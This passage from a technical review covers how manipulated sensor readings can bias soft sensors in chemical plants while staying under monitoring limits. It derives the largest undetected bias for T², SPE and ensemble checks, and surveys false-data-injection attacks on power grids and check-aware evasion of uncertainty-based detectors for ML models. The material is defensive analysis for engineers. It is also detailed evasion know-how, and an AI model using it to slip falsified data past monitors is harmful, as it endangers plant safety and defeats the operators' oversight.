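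False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, which in a plant could include a new feedstock or production rate, can also trigger the test, because it detects any difference from the reference set in the properties it measures. Even steady operation could cause a false alarm, because the test treats inputs as interchangeable, while readings taken minutes apart are usually very similar. An hour of normal operation would therefore vary much less than a reference set drawn from several months, and the test could flag it as an attack. Engineers would need to compare the new hour with other complete hours from the plant's record instead of shuffling individual input vectors.

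## How large a bias can stay inside the limits?

Engineers can calculate how far a manipulation could shift a soft sensor's estimate before a check raises a warning. They don't need to simulate an attack, because this undetected bias depends on the soft sensor's coefficients, the covariance of the training inputs and the check's limit. The derivations below are original unless a source is named.

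Process engineers already calculate something similar for accidental faults. *On a New Definition of a Stochastic-based Accuracy Concept* (Bagajewicz, 2005) describes an error figure for estimates that adds the largest undetected bias to the standard deviation. In an example with three flow meters, this worst-case figure was 6.30, while the average over random failures and repairs was 1.89. Bagajewicz considers the worst case too conservative, which is reasonable for meters that fail by chance, but an attacker can choose the worst case. Control engineers have applied worst-case reasoning to attacks. For example, *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) computes the most damaging steady bias that stays below a detector's threshold.

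### A linear soft sensor with a T² limit

Let x be the vector of readings, each expressed as a deviation from its training mean. A linear soft sensor's estimate then differs from its average by βᵀx, where β holds the coefficients. The T² check passes any input with xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ c, where S is the training covariance and c is the limit.

To find the largest estimate that passes, rescale the readings so that the training data are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 in every direction. The rescaled input is u = S^(−½)x. T² is then the squared length of u, and the estimate is the product of u with the vector S^(½)β. This product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and it then equals the product of their lengths. The length of u can be at most √c, so

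largest estimate = √(c βᵀSβ)

The quantity βᵀSβ is the variance of the fitted values, which are the soft sensor's estimates for its training inputs. A T² limit of c therefore lets the estimate move up to √c standard deviations of the fitted values away from its average. If the true input is at the mean, that distance is the largest undetected bias.

For the two neighbouring thermometers, the correlation is 0.9 and the T² limit is 9.21, so √c is 3.03. If the soft sensor adds the readings, β is (1, 1) and the fitted values have a variance of 3.8. The largest undetected bias is 3.03 × 1.95, or 5.92, when both thermometers read 2.96. Range limits of ±3 would allow a bias of 6, so T² adds almost no protection here.

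The result is very different if the attacker can change only one thermometer. Shifting one reading by d while the other stays at 0 gives a T² of d² ÷ 0.19, which reaches the limit when d is 1.32. A range limit of ±3 on that reading would allow a bias of 3.

Now suppose the soft sensor subtracts the second reading from the first, so β is (1, −1). The fitted values have a variance of only 0.2. The undetected bias can reach 1.36 if the attacker changes both readings and 1.32 if they change one, so controlling the second thermometer adds only 0.04. Changing the difference between the readings breaks their usual agreement, whichever thermometer moves. The sum can rise while the readings still agree, but only if both move.

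A bias of 1.36 in the difference could be as harmful as a bias of 5.92 in the sum if small differences matter to the plant. The output of a soft sensor that uses the difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.45, so 1.36 is about three standard deviations, as 5.92 is for the sum.

### When the true input is not at the mean

The inputs x and −x have the same T² but opposite estimates. In the example with the sum, estimates that pass the check therefore range from −5.92 to 5.92. If the true readings were at the low end, an attacker could move the estimate to the high end, a bias of 11.8, without changing T² from 9.21. In general, the largest upward bias that passes is 5.92 minus the current estimate.

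Manipulation can also lower the score. Suppose both thermometers' true readings are 2.5, so their sum is 5 and T² is 6.58. If someone replaces both readings with 0, the bias is −5 and T² falls to zero, its lowest possible value, even though the column is far from its normal state.

These figures apply to an attacker who can set the reported values exactly. An attacker who can only add a fixed offset to changing readings must use a smaller bias to stay inside the limits. An offset of 2.96 on both thermometers would cross the T² limit more than half the time, because the true readings vary around their mean and this variation often adds to the offset.

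### Why the limit grows with the number of inputs

T² adds up variation from every input, so its limit has to rise as inputs are added. For normally distributed readings, the 99 percent limit is 9.21 with two inputs, 24.7 with eleven and 37.6 with twenty. A manipulated estimate can therefore be as far as 3.0, 5.0 and 6.1 standard deviations of the fitted values from their mean, respectively, before T² exceeds its limit. However many inputs the soft sensor has, 99 percent of genuine estimates are within 2.6 standard deviations of the mean.

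A separate limit on the estimate, set at 2.6 standard deviations, would therefore be tighter than T² in all three cases. It would cause up to one more false alarm per hundred inputs. It would also trigger a warning whenever the product really was far from normal, which is when operators most need the estimate.

Limits used in practice can be looser than theoretical ones. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a monitor for a simulated chemical process with 42 inputs, including 34 process measurements. Its designers fitted PCA to 3,040 samples from normal operation and used a T² limit of 67.9, above the theoretical 42.1. If a linear soft sensor used only the retained directions, its estimate could move 8.2 standard deviations without exceeding the limit they used, compared with 6.5 for the theoretical limit.

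### What SPE adds

After PCA, T² covers only the retained directions, so on its own it places no limit on changes in the others. If q is the SPE limit, the two limits together give

largest estimate = √c × (standard deviation of the fitted values from the retained directions) + √q × (length of the part of β outside those directions)

The two terms add because the attacker can use up each limit separately. For the thermometers, with only the main direction retained, c is 6.63 and q is 0.66. The undetected biases from a true input at the mean are:

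| Check | Sum, both changed | Sum, one changed | Difference, both changed | Difference, one changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits of ±3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| T² in both directions | 5.92 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| T² in main direction only | 5.02 | 5.02 | no limit | 5.02 |
| T² in main direction, plus SPE | 5.02 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

SPE helps most with the soft sensor that subtracts the readings, where it limits an otherwise unlimited bias to 1.15. It does not reduce the possible bias in the sum when both readings change, because raising both equally keeps the input on the line that describes normal data. The limits in the last row are slightly tighter than those in the second partly because the last row uses two tests, each with its own false alarms.

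The classic demonstration of this gap comes from electricity grids. Grid operators can't measure some quantities directly, such as the voltage angle at each junction, so they estimate them from many power meters. The simplified linear model is z = Hx + e, where z holds the meter readings, x the unknown quantities, H the known relationship between them and e the measurement noise. The usual check compares the actual readings with those calculated from the estimates, and raises a warning if the difference, called the residual, is too large.

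Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check can't detect an error that fits the model. If the false data added to the readings equal Hc for some vector c, the estimates shift by exactly c. The implied readings then shift by Hc as well, so the residual stays the same:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Here x̂ is the original estimate. SPE also misses shifts within the retained directions, but the grid check has no counterpart to T². The undetected error on the grid could therefore be arbitrarily large, whereas T² limits the sum of the thermometers to 5.02.

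Liu and colleagues showed that in a system with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always introduce an undetectable error. Their largest test grid had 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns, so an attacker would need 823 meters to be certain of success. But an undetectable error was possible with just four well-chosen meters, because most readings depend on only a few of the unknowns. When the meters were chosen at random, an attacker needed about 30 percent of them for a 60 percent chance of success.

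The journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), covers the case where the untouched meters make a perfect match impossible. An attacker can still use the margin that the check leaves for ordinary noise. The largest error is finite and equals that margin multiplied by a constant that depends on the grid and on which meters the attacker controls. In simulations where the attacker had at most 10 percent of the meters, most individual estimates on the largest grid could shift by no more than 2 units, but a few could shift by as much as 8.5. The threshold was illustrative, so the contrast between estimates is more informative than the sizes of the shifts.

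Liu and colleagues also stress that real grids limit these attacks. An attacker would need to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often, and be able to alter readings at protected sites. For a soft sensor, the corresponding knowledge is how the readings normally vary together, which may be easier to learn because anyone with a copy of the plant's historical readings could estimate it.

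### Familiar inputs from the wrong moment

For Bayesian linear regression, a limit on predictive variance works like a limit on T², so the same derivation gives the undetected bias. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) attacks a simple model that shows how little the variance may change. The model has two independent inputs with a variance of 1, coefficients of −1 and 2, and a noise variance of 1. It learns from 700 samples, and the attacker wants it to estimate 3. If the true input is at the mean, the smallest change that achieves this gives an epistemic variance of about 0.0026, compared with an average of about 0.0029 over the training inputs. The altered input would therefore appear slightly closer to the training data than a typical genuine one. The total predictive variance for a new measurement would rise from 1 to 1.003.

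With a nonlinear kernel, the region of low variance has no simple formula, but it always includes the training inputs. At each training input, the variance of the underlying function is below the noise variance, regardless of the laboratory value. In the earlier example, the training inputs were 0 and 1, with laboratory values of 0 and 2. Moving the reading from 0 to 1 biases the estimate by 1.95, but the variance is 0.010 at both points.

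The forged reading in this example is a real reading from another moment. The variance correctly shows that the model can make a reliable estimate for a reading of 1, but it can't show that the true reading is 0.

This gives a minimum for the undetected bias of any check that examines only the current input vector. If the attacker can change every reading,

undetected bias ≥ highest estimate among past inputs that pass the check − current estimate

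Engineers can find this minimum by running the soft sensor and the check on the plant's own records. It holds for neural networks and density limits as well as Gaussian processes, and requires no assumption about how the readings are distributed. At the depropanizer, a check with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would accept about 31,700 of the recorded input vectors, including many from operating conditions far from today's.

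### Directions in which the models agree

For a small change δ in the inputs, the estimate of ensemble member i changes by approximately gᵢᵀδ, where gᵢ holds that member's local slopes, one for each input. If all the members' estimates change by the same amount, the ensemble's average changes but the disagreement between members does not, so the disagreement cannot reveal the manipulation.

For five members, this requires four equations:

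(g₂ − g₁)ᵀδ = 0, (g₃ − g₁)ᵀδ = 0, (g₄ − g₁)ᵀδ = 0, (g₅ − g₁)ᵀδ = 0

With 20 inputs, δ has 20 components, so four linear equations leave at least 16 independent directions in which δ can change without affecting disagreement to first order. Changes in some of these directions also shift the average estimate, unless the average slope is a linear combination of the four slope differences.

For example, one ensemble member might estimate x₁ + 0.5x₂ and another 0.8x₁ + 0.7x₂. Raising only the first reading by 1 shifts the estimates by 1.0 and 0.8, so they move apart. Raising both readings by 1 shifts each estimate by 1.5, so the disagreement stays the same. If these readings came from the neighbouring thermometers, raising both would also preserve their usual correlation. In practice, changes that preserve the usual correlation are also likely to leave the disagreement largely unchanged, because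 members trained on the same data learn most reliably how the estimate responds to changes that occur often in that data.

If the members were linear, the bias in such a direction would have no limit. A neural network's slopes change as the input moves, so the result holds only for small changes, and a large one may cause disagreement. Engineers would have to measure how far the agreement extends, because it depends on the networks.

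An ensemble of twenty-one members could have no direction in which the inputs can change without changing the members' disagreement, but disagreement might still rise too slowly to cause a warning. For example, the earlier ensemble of three members with similar temperature slopes has one input and no such direction, yet a variance threshold of 0.05 would allow a bias of about 5.5.

Adding SPE reduces the number of free directions but may not remove them all. Suppose PCA on the 20 inputs retains six directions. To keep SPE unchanged, the attacker must stay within those six, and keeping the disagreement of five members unchanged removes at most four of them. At least two directions remain, and the T² limit determines how far the attacker can move along them.

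### Readings the attacker can't change

An untouched reading reduces the undetected bias when it helps to predict the readings that the attacker changes. If the untouched readings are at their mean, the T² limit gives

undetected bias = √c × (standard deviation of the estimate once the untouched readings are known)

If one thermometer is altered, its variance given the untouched one is 0.19, and √(9.21 × 0.19) is the 1.32 found earlier. The range of values that stay inside the limit narrows further when the untouched reading is unusual. If the second thermometer truly reads 2, the first can read only between 0.8 and 2.8 without exceeding the limit.

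Strong correlation helps only if at least one of the correlated readings is out of the attacker's reach. For the soft sensor that adds two thermometers, the undetected bias varies with the correlation as follows:

| Correlation | One reading changed | Both readings changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 5.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.32 | 5.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 6.05 |

A protected reading can help even if the soft sensor doesn't use it. Suppose engineers add a third thermometer that has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others, and include it only in the T² check. The limit rises to 11.3. If the attacker can't change the third thermometer, the largest undetected bias in the sum of the first two falls from 5.92 to 2.52. But if the attacker can change all three, that bias rises to 6.57, because the extra input has only raised the limit. Anyone adding sensors to improve a check should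 therefore consider whether the same intrusion could reach them all.

For power grids, *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect the errors that fit the linear model. These are the fewest readings that can determine all the unknowns. If the attacker can't change them, any false shift in the unknowns would contradict at least one of them. The largest test grid would need about 300 of its 1,122 meters protected.

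*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wrong an aircraft's estimated position and orientation could be when a neural network mislocates part of the runway in a camera image. Its check, like SPE, measures how well the data fit together. The calculation also needs assumptions about which measurements may be false, because without them the error bound is infinite.

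The runway's four corners provide eight coordinates for determining six unknowns in position and orientation. If one corner is false, the other three still provide six coordinates, enough to determine the unknowns and give a finite bound. If two are false, only four correct coordinates remain, which is too few for the method to monitor. Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently, with equal probability. A plant could use the same calculation against manipulation, but it would have to replace that assumption with a judgement about which sensors one attacker could reach together.

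That judgement is difficult, so engineers may prefer to calculate the undetected bias for every combination of readings. This generally becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* proves that finding the most damaging undetected change to a limited number of sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But the depropanizer has only nine separate readings, since two of its eleven inputs are ratios, so engineers can calculate the bias for all 511 combinations.

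An ensemble also benefits when the attacker can't alter every reading. If an attacker controls all 20 inputs to a five-member ensemble, there are at least 16 independent directions in which the inputs can change without changing the members' disagreement. With control of five inputs, there is at least one such direction. With four or fewer, there may be none, but disagreement can still rise too slowly as the bias grows to cross its threshold.

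### Memory of recent values

A forged vector may look normal on its own but not fit with the previous hour's data, so a check could also limit how fast the estimate changes. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations per sample, a manipulation at the debutanizer could shift the estimate by at most about 0.8 standard deviations during the eight-sample delay before the laboratory value arrives. At the depropanizer, days pass between laboratory values, so a slow manipulation would have time to reach the full bias that the other limits allow.

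A test that combines scores over time can also leave less room for a steady bias. One such test, the cumulative sum, adds up how far recent scores exceed an allowance. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares it with testing each moment separately in a stable control system, for manipulations that never raise an alarm. At false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent, the upper bound on the steady error was at least twice as large with the separate test. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) also found that adding scores over a window leaves less room for manipulation than testing single moments, provided the false-alarm rate is low. In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), the set of undetected biases shrinks as the window gets longer and grows as the threshold rises. These tests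 compare readings with the predictions of a dynamic model, so the figures don't transfer directly to a soft sensor with a T² limit.

For the sum of the two thermometer readings, the effect depends on what the check averages. The figures below hold if genuine inputs are independent and the attacker reports the same false vector throughout the window.

| Inputs in the window | Undetected bias, limit on average T² | Undetected bias, limit on T² of the average input |
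|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 3.21 | 0.84 |

Averaging the T² scores can't reduce the undetected bias below 2.76, however long the window. Genuine inputs have an average T² of 2, which an attacker can always match. Averaging the inputs before computing T² is more effective because genuine deviations point in different directions and partly cancel, while a steady manipulation remains.

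A window should supplement the single-input limit, because a window alone can allow a larger brief bias. If nine of ten inputs are genuine and have the usual average score, the tenth could have a T² of 19.6 without raising the average above its limit. That corresponds to a bias of 8.6, compared with 5.92 under the single-input limit. Rules that wait for confirmation can also miss a large, brief bias. *OperAItor* confirms a fault only after a score has exceeded its limit for three consecutive samples, half a minute apart. This prevents false alarms from isolated spikes, but it means the limits do not restrict the size of a bias that lasts for one or two samples.

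Averaging inputs would help less in a real plant than in the table, because successive readings are not independent and the limit would have to allow for genuine changes in operating conditions.

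## What happens when the attacker knows the check?

A check-aware attacker looks for the change in the readings that

maximises |f(x + δ) − f(x)| while keeping u(x + δ) at or below the threshold

where f is the soft sensor, x the true input vector, δ the change and u the check's score. For a linear soft sensor with a T² limit, the formula in the previous section solves this exactly. Most neural networks and Gaussian processes have no such formula, so researchers search for damaging inputs by computer. A successful search proves that the check can fail. After an unsuccessful one, a better search might still succeed.

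None of the experiments below attacked a soft sensor protected by one of the three checks. The closest involve Bayesian regression on public data, a simulated chemical plant and forecasts of electricity demand. The rest involve image and email classifiers.

### Bayesian regression with no alarm

Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regression on three data sets. The first has 4,898 white wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. The second has 768 buildings, each with eight features and a heating load. The third has 20,640 records of California housing, each with eight features and a median house value. The attacks tried to move each estimate to twice the average value in the training data. The size of an attack is the straight-line distance between the true and altered inputs.

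| Data set | Distance from target, no attack | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 | Error against true value, no attack | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 |
| Buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 |

All figures are root-mean-square values. An attack of size 0.2 closed 84 percent of the distance to the target on the housing data, but even the larger attack closed only 41 percent on the buildings data.

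These attacks were limited in size, but they did not have to keep the model's uncertainty low enough to avoid an alarm, so they were check-unaware. They show how far an attacker can bias a Bayesian model, but not how much of that bias would escape a warning. A simple limit on the estimate would clearly catch some of it. Wine scores in the data run from 3 to 8 and average about 6, so the attacker's target was about 12. At size 0.5, a typical estimate would be above 10.

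In another test, a winery declares slightly altered measurements to a rating agency, which uses a small Bayesian neural network to value the wine. An attack of size 0.5 raised the expected value from about 1.4 to the target of 3. For one wine, Arce and colleagues list the changes in an attack of size 0.3. The measurements appear to be scaled so that the lowest recorded value is 0 and the highest is 1, and the changes push at least one measurement below 0. A range limit, the simplest applicability-domain check, would have flagged this. But an attacker who knew the range limits could shift more of the change to other measurements. A rough linear calculation from the listed changes suggests that this would reduce the attack's effect by less than a fifth.

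Arce and colleagues also designed attacks that control the estimate and its variance together. An attacker who knows the check could use these to raise the estimate while leaving the variance unchanged. But in the regression tests, they always targeted a larger variance. For one wine, they aimed to double the estimate and quadruple the variance. An attack of size 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9, but the variance also rose noticeably, so a variance check might have given a warning.

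### How much the attacker has to know

A plant might hope that attackers won't know its model well enough to do this. Arce and colleagues tested that hope on the wine network by preparing attacks with incomplete knowledge and then applying them to the real model. The distance from the target started at about 1.6. With an attack of size 0.5, it ended as follows:

| What the attacker lacked | Remaining distance from target |
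|---|---|
| The network's design | almost none, as with full knowledge |
| The 4 least useful of the 11 measurements | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most useful measurements | 1.36 |

Keeping the network's design secret gave almost no protection. Limiting access to the data helped more, and hiding the measurements that most affect the estimate helped most. A plant is therefore better protected by restricting access to its historical readings than by keeping its soft sensor's code secret.

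The defender did better on artificial data, where the attacker had different training data from the same source and different prior assumptions about the coefficients. Attacks on the estimate worked about as well as with full knowledge up to size 0.3, and less well beyond that. Attempts to raise the uncertainty without moving the estimate failed at every size. Controlling the uncertainty seems to require more exact knowledge than controlling the estimate, which would also make a variance check harder to evade, but one artificial data set with two inputs is weak evidence for this.

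### Raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it

Arce and colleagues compared the two directions of attack on a Bayesian neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its predictions normally have low entropy for digits and high entropy for pictures of letters, which were not in its training data. One set of attacks tried to raise the entropy for digits, and another tried to lower it for letters.

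Raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it, but attacks of size 0.5 in both directions nearly eliminated the difference in uncertainty between digits and letters. A simulated filter then kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy. Before the attack, these were mostly predictions for digits, so their accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply, however strict the filter was.

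This sounds reassuring for a variance check, since an attacker who wants to avoid a warning needs low uncertainty. But the letters were unfamiliar to begin with, whereas someone who falsifies a plant's readings usually starts from a genuine input vector that already has a low score. That attacker only has to keep the score low, and nothing in the digit experiment shows that this is hard. (Attacks that raise uncertainty in order to cause false alarms are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

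### A simulated chemical plant

The most relevant process-control evidence comes from the Tennessee Eastman simulation. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos protected five safety-critical readings: the reactor's pressure, temperature and liquid level, and the liquid levels in the separator and product stripper. A separate regression model predicts each reading from 36 other measurements and nine control inputs, and an alarm sounds if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. Each model is in effect a soft sensor for a quantity that also has its own instrument.

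The attacker falsifies a critical reading directly. If the reported pressure is too low, for example, the controller raises the real pressure. To avoid an alarm, the attacker also has to alter other readings so that the predicted pressure falls with the reported one. If the prediction and the reading agreed before the attack, then

largest undetected change = alarm threshold + largest shift the attacker can cause in the prediction

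where the shift must not set off any of the other four alarms. The last term is the bias of a soft sensor. Someone who controls only the pressure reading can't shift the prediction, so the threshold alone limits the change.

Neural networks predicted the critical readings more accurately than linear regression did, but they also allowed larger undetected changes, often much larger. The formula suggests that this happens because the attacker can shift a network's prediction further, which can outweigh the network's lower threshold. For example, if a linear model has a threshold of 1.0 and the attacker can shift its prediction by 2, the undetected change is 3. If a neural network has a threshold of 0.5 but the attacker can shift its prediction by 6, the undetected change is 6.5. The network would be the better choice only if the attacker controlled few of its inputs. An average of the two models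 was also more vulnerable than linear regression alone. That result concerns only the accuracy of the averaged prediction, because the researchers did not use disagreement between the two models as a warning.

In one of the study's simulated attacks, a false reading caused the reactor pressure to pass its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals after two hours. The researchers present this run before they introduce the alarms and do not state that it evaded them, so it shows the danger of false readings more than the weakness of the check.

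The setup in one power-grid study is closer to a soft sensor with a separate check. In *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Xingyu Zhou and colleagues used one model to forecast electricity demand from smart meters and another to detect attacks on the forecast. According to the abstract, archived on CPS-VO, an attacker who knew both models could still affect the forecast, even with control of only part of the network.

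### When the Gaussian process sets the alarm

Li, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, in *Adversarial Gaussian Process Regression in Sensor Networks*, replaced the fixed thresholds on the Tennessee Eastman process with Gaussian-process intervals. The work also appeared as a book chapter in 2021. A Gaussian process predicts each reading from the others and gives a standard deviation, and the reading passes if

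|reading − prediction| ≤ z × standard deviation

where z depends on the chosen confidence level and is 2.58 for a 99 percent interval. The attacker tries to push the reactor pressure reading as far as possible from its true value while every reading stays inside its interval and the number of altered readings stays within a limit.

As with the dropout fault detector described earlier, high variance makes this alarm more tolerant, here because it widens the interval. The figures below show how much more tolerant the alarm becomes in the earlier example of a Gaussian process with one training input. They are for a 99 percent interval and include measurement noise.

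| Distance from the training input, in length scales | Standard deviation | Error the alarm tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.57 |

An attacker who moves the other readings one length scale away from familiar data can therefore falsify the critical reading by almost six times as much. Raising uncertainty now helps the attacker stay hidden, and Arce and colleagues found that raising it is easier than lowering it.

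A separate check on the variance is again the remedy. If it warns whenever the variance of the underlying function exceeds 0.23, the other readings must stay within half a length scale of the training input to avoid a warning, and the tolerated error can't exceed 1.26.

### Choosing thresholds with an attacker in mind

Ghafouri and colleagues chose alarm thresholds by considering both what an attacker would do and how many false alarms would occur. Their method starts from ordinary thresholds and finds the critical reading that an undetected attack could change most. It tightens that reading's threshold and loosens the threshold of the reading that an attack could change least, keeping the total number of false alarms the same. It repeats this until the worst case stops improving.

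At first, the stripper level was the most vulnerable reading and the reactor temperature was the least vulnerable. Adjusting the linear detectors' thresholds significantly reduced the effect of attacks on the most vulnerable readings without increasing total false alarms.

A plant might gain modestly by giving its most vulnerable reading a larger share of the allowed false alarms. Suppose five alarms equally share a total false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and prediction errors follow a normal distribution. Each threshold is then 3.09 standard deviations. If the most vulnerable reading gets 0.8 percentage points of the total rate, its threshold falls to 2.65, a reduction of 14 percent, while the other four thresholds rise to 3.48. The reduction is modest because a normal distribution has thin tails, so lowering the threshold slightly causes many more false alarms. Plants whose errors have heavier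 tails could gain more.

Another option is to make the threshold unpredictable. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) discusses earlier work on switching thresholds and on the trade-off between false alarms and the largest effect of an undetected attack. For the sum of the two neighbouring thermometers, a fixed T² limit of 9.21 gives 1 percent false alarms and allows a bias of 5.92. If the plant instead picks a limit at random for each input, using 5.99 about 18 percent of the time and 13.8 otherwise, the average false-alarm rate is still 1 percent.

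An attacker who wants to be certain to avoid a warning now has to assume the lower limit, which allows a bias of only 4.77. One who accepts some risk can use the higher limit and cause a bias of 7.25, with an 18 percent chance of a warning on each input. Over ten inputs, the chance of at least one warning is 87 percent. Random limits therefore help detect a long manipulation but make a single large falsification more attractive. They also depend on the attacker not learning which limit is in use.

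### Early attacks on uncertainty detectors

Detectors for altered images can fail against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors on handwritten digits and photographs of ten kinds of object, and defeated every detector.

One of the detectors ran the network 30 times on each image with dropout, added up the variances of the class probabilities, and rejected the image if the total was too high. Against older, weaker attacks on images of digits, it caught 96 percent of altered images with under 1 percent false alarms. Against a stronger attack that didn't take the detector into account, it caught 75 percent for digits and 95 percent for photographs.

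The detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first check-aware attack, a result that could have been mistaken for robustness. Carlini and Wagner found that their search had combined the classifier's output and the uncertainty in a way that made good solutions hard to find. With a different formulation, they succeeded 98 percent of the time against the same detector.

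They also tested counterparts of two applicability-domain methods. One used PCA on the pixels and looked for unusual activity in directions that barely vary in normal images, much as SPE does. It worked on digits only because the border of a digit image is almost always black and the attacks left faint marks there. On photographs, it found no difference between altered and normal images. Even on digits, an attacker could avoid detection by changing the image only in directions that normally vary.

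The other method used kernel density estimation on the network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. On photographs it failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, because the altered image was in a denser region than the original 80 percent of the time. On digits it made attacks harder. The average change needed rose from 2.05 to fool the classifier alone to 3.81 to fool both the classifier and the detector, which is large enough for people to begin noticing. An attacker with only 5 percent of the training data could evade the detector as well as one with nearly all of it.

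A density limit might restrict attacks on a soft sensor more than the photograph results suggest, because a soft sensor with a dozen inputs is simpler than images of digits, which are themselves much simpler than photographs. Carlini and Wagner warn against generalizing in the other direction, from digits to harder problems, because several detectors that hindered attacks on digits did not hinder attacks on photographs.

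### Confident errors from Gaussian processes

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested check-aware attacks on Gaussian-process classifiers trained on spam, two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items. They looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier choose the wrong class with over 95 percent confidence, without raising its uncertainty above the level for the original input. Grosse and Pfaff had used the same emails and digits in 2017 to test attacks that didn't account for the check.

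The attack succeeded on every input tested, although the confidence often ended slightly below the target, at about 94.8 percent. Requiring low uncertainty made little difference to the size of the change. The average change per feature rose from 0.006 to 0.008 for emails and from 0.029 to 0.030 for the digits 3 and 8, and it stayed at 0.053 for the digits 1 and 9.

Geometry helps explain why the extra requirement cost so little. Consider a small change of fixed size, and let θ be the angle between the direction that raises the estimate fastest and the direction that raises the uncertainty fastest. If θ is less than 90 degrees and the attacker must not raise the uncertainty at all, then

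bias with the check ÷ bias without the check = sin θ

When the direction that moves the estimate most is 30 degrees from the direction that raises the uncertainty most, the check halves the bias. At 60 degrees it removes only 13 percent, and at 90 degrees or more it removes nothing. With many inputs, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular. A typical angle would leave about 95 percent of the bias for 11 inputs, and almost all of it for an image with hundreds of pixels. A limit on uncertainty therefore strongly protects against small changes only when the readings that move the estimate most also raise the uncertainty most. Engineers can calculate this angle for their own soft sensor at any input, but it is a poor guide to the effect of large changes, because the directions shift.

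The attacks also worked on models that Grosse and colleagues had not used to prepare them. A Bayesian neural network misclassified many of the altered inputs, often with low uncertainty. On attacks prepared against an ordinary neural network, however, its uncertainty was higher when it was wrong. A plant that replaces a Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, or adds one as a second check, may therefore still miss a manipulation designed against the Gaussian process.

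### A network trained to doubt unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales (2018) reported a contrasting result from the same period in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They used a classifier trained partly on unfamiliar images, which learns to give confident predictions for normal images and to spread probability over all the classes for unfamiliar ones. Dropout and ordinary ensembles are not trained to do this, so they rely on their members happening to disagree where training data are missing.

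Malinin and Gales report that attacks were very difficult to construct even with full knowledge of the detection method, and that attackers without access to the network never evaded detection. They also argue for measuring attacks by their joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it both changes the prediction and escapes detection. If 90 of 100 attacks change the prediction and 30 of those 90 pass the check, the joint success rate is 30 percent.

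The reported joint success rate is calculated at the threshold where it equals the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine inputs that the check rejects. A joint success rate of 10 percent would come with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, or 24 false alarms a day for a soft sensor that receives an input every 6 minutes. A plant might tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent, and at that threshold more attacks would pass.

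This result, too, depends on how good the search for attacks was, so Carlini and Wagner's experience with dropout is a reason for caution. But Malinin and Gales also argue that the defence should work because small changes to an image usually produce something no camera would record. A network trained to be uncertain about such images will, on this argument, detect them. The exceptions are altered images that still look natural. Malinin and Gales accept that no detector can avoid these, but they expect them only near the boundary between two classes.

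That last step doesn't carry over to soft sensors. A photograph of a cat is usually far from any natural photograph that the network would classify as a dog, so an attacker limited to small changes can rarely use a natural image. A distillation column moves continuously between operating conditions, so even small changes can usually produce readings that were genuine at another moment, and the network's uncertainty shouldn't rise in response. Training on unfamiliar inputs would still help against forged vectors with broken correlations, if engineers could supply suitable examples. Malinin and Gales could take theirs from another public collection of photographs, but a plant would have to simulate or invent readings that its equipment has never produced.

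## Can a check be proved to catch every harmful manipulation?

Only a proof can show that a check is safe from attacks nobody has tried yet. For a linear soft sensor with a T² limit, the formula for undetected bias already provides such a proof. Neural networks and Gaussian processes need other methods, which usually cover only manipulations up to a chosen size. The experiments below used images, emails, artificial data and simulated agents, not soft sensors.

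### Detecting is almost as hard as classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are nearly equivalent tasks, even though a detector can reject anything suspicious. Suppose a classifier with a detector classifies a clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version altered by up to ε. One can then build a second classifier that never rejects an image and is correct for every change up to ε/2.

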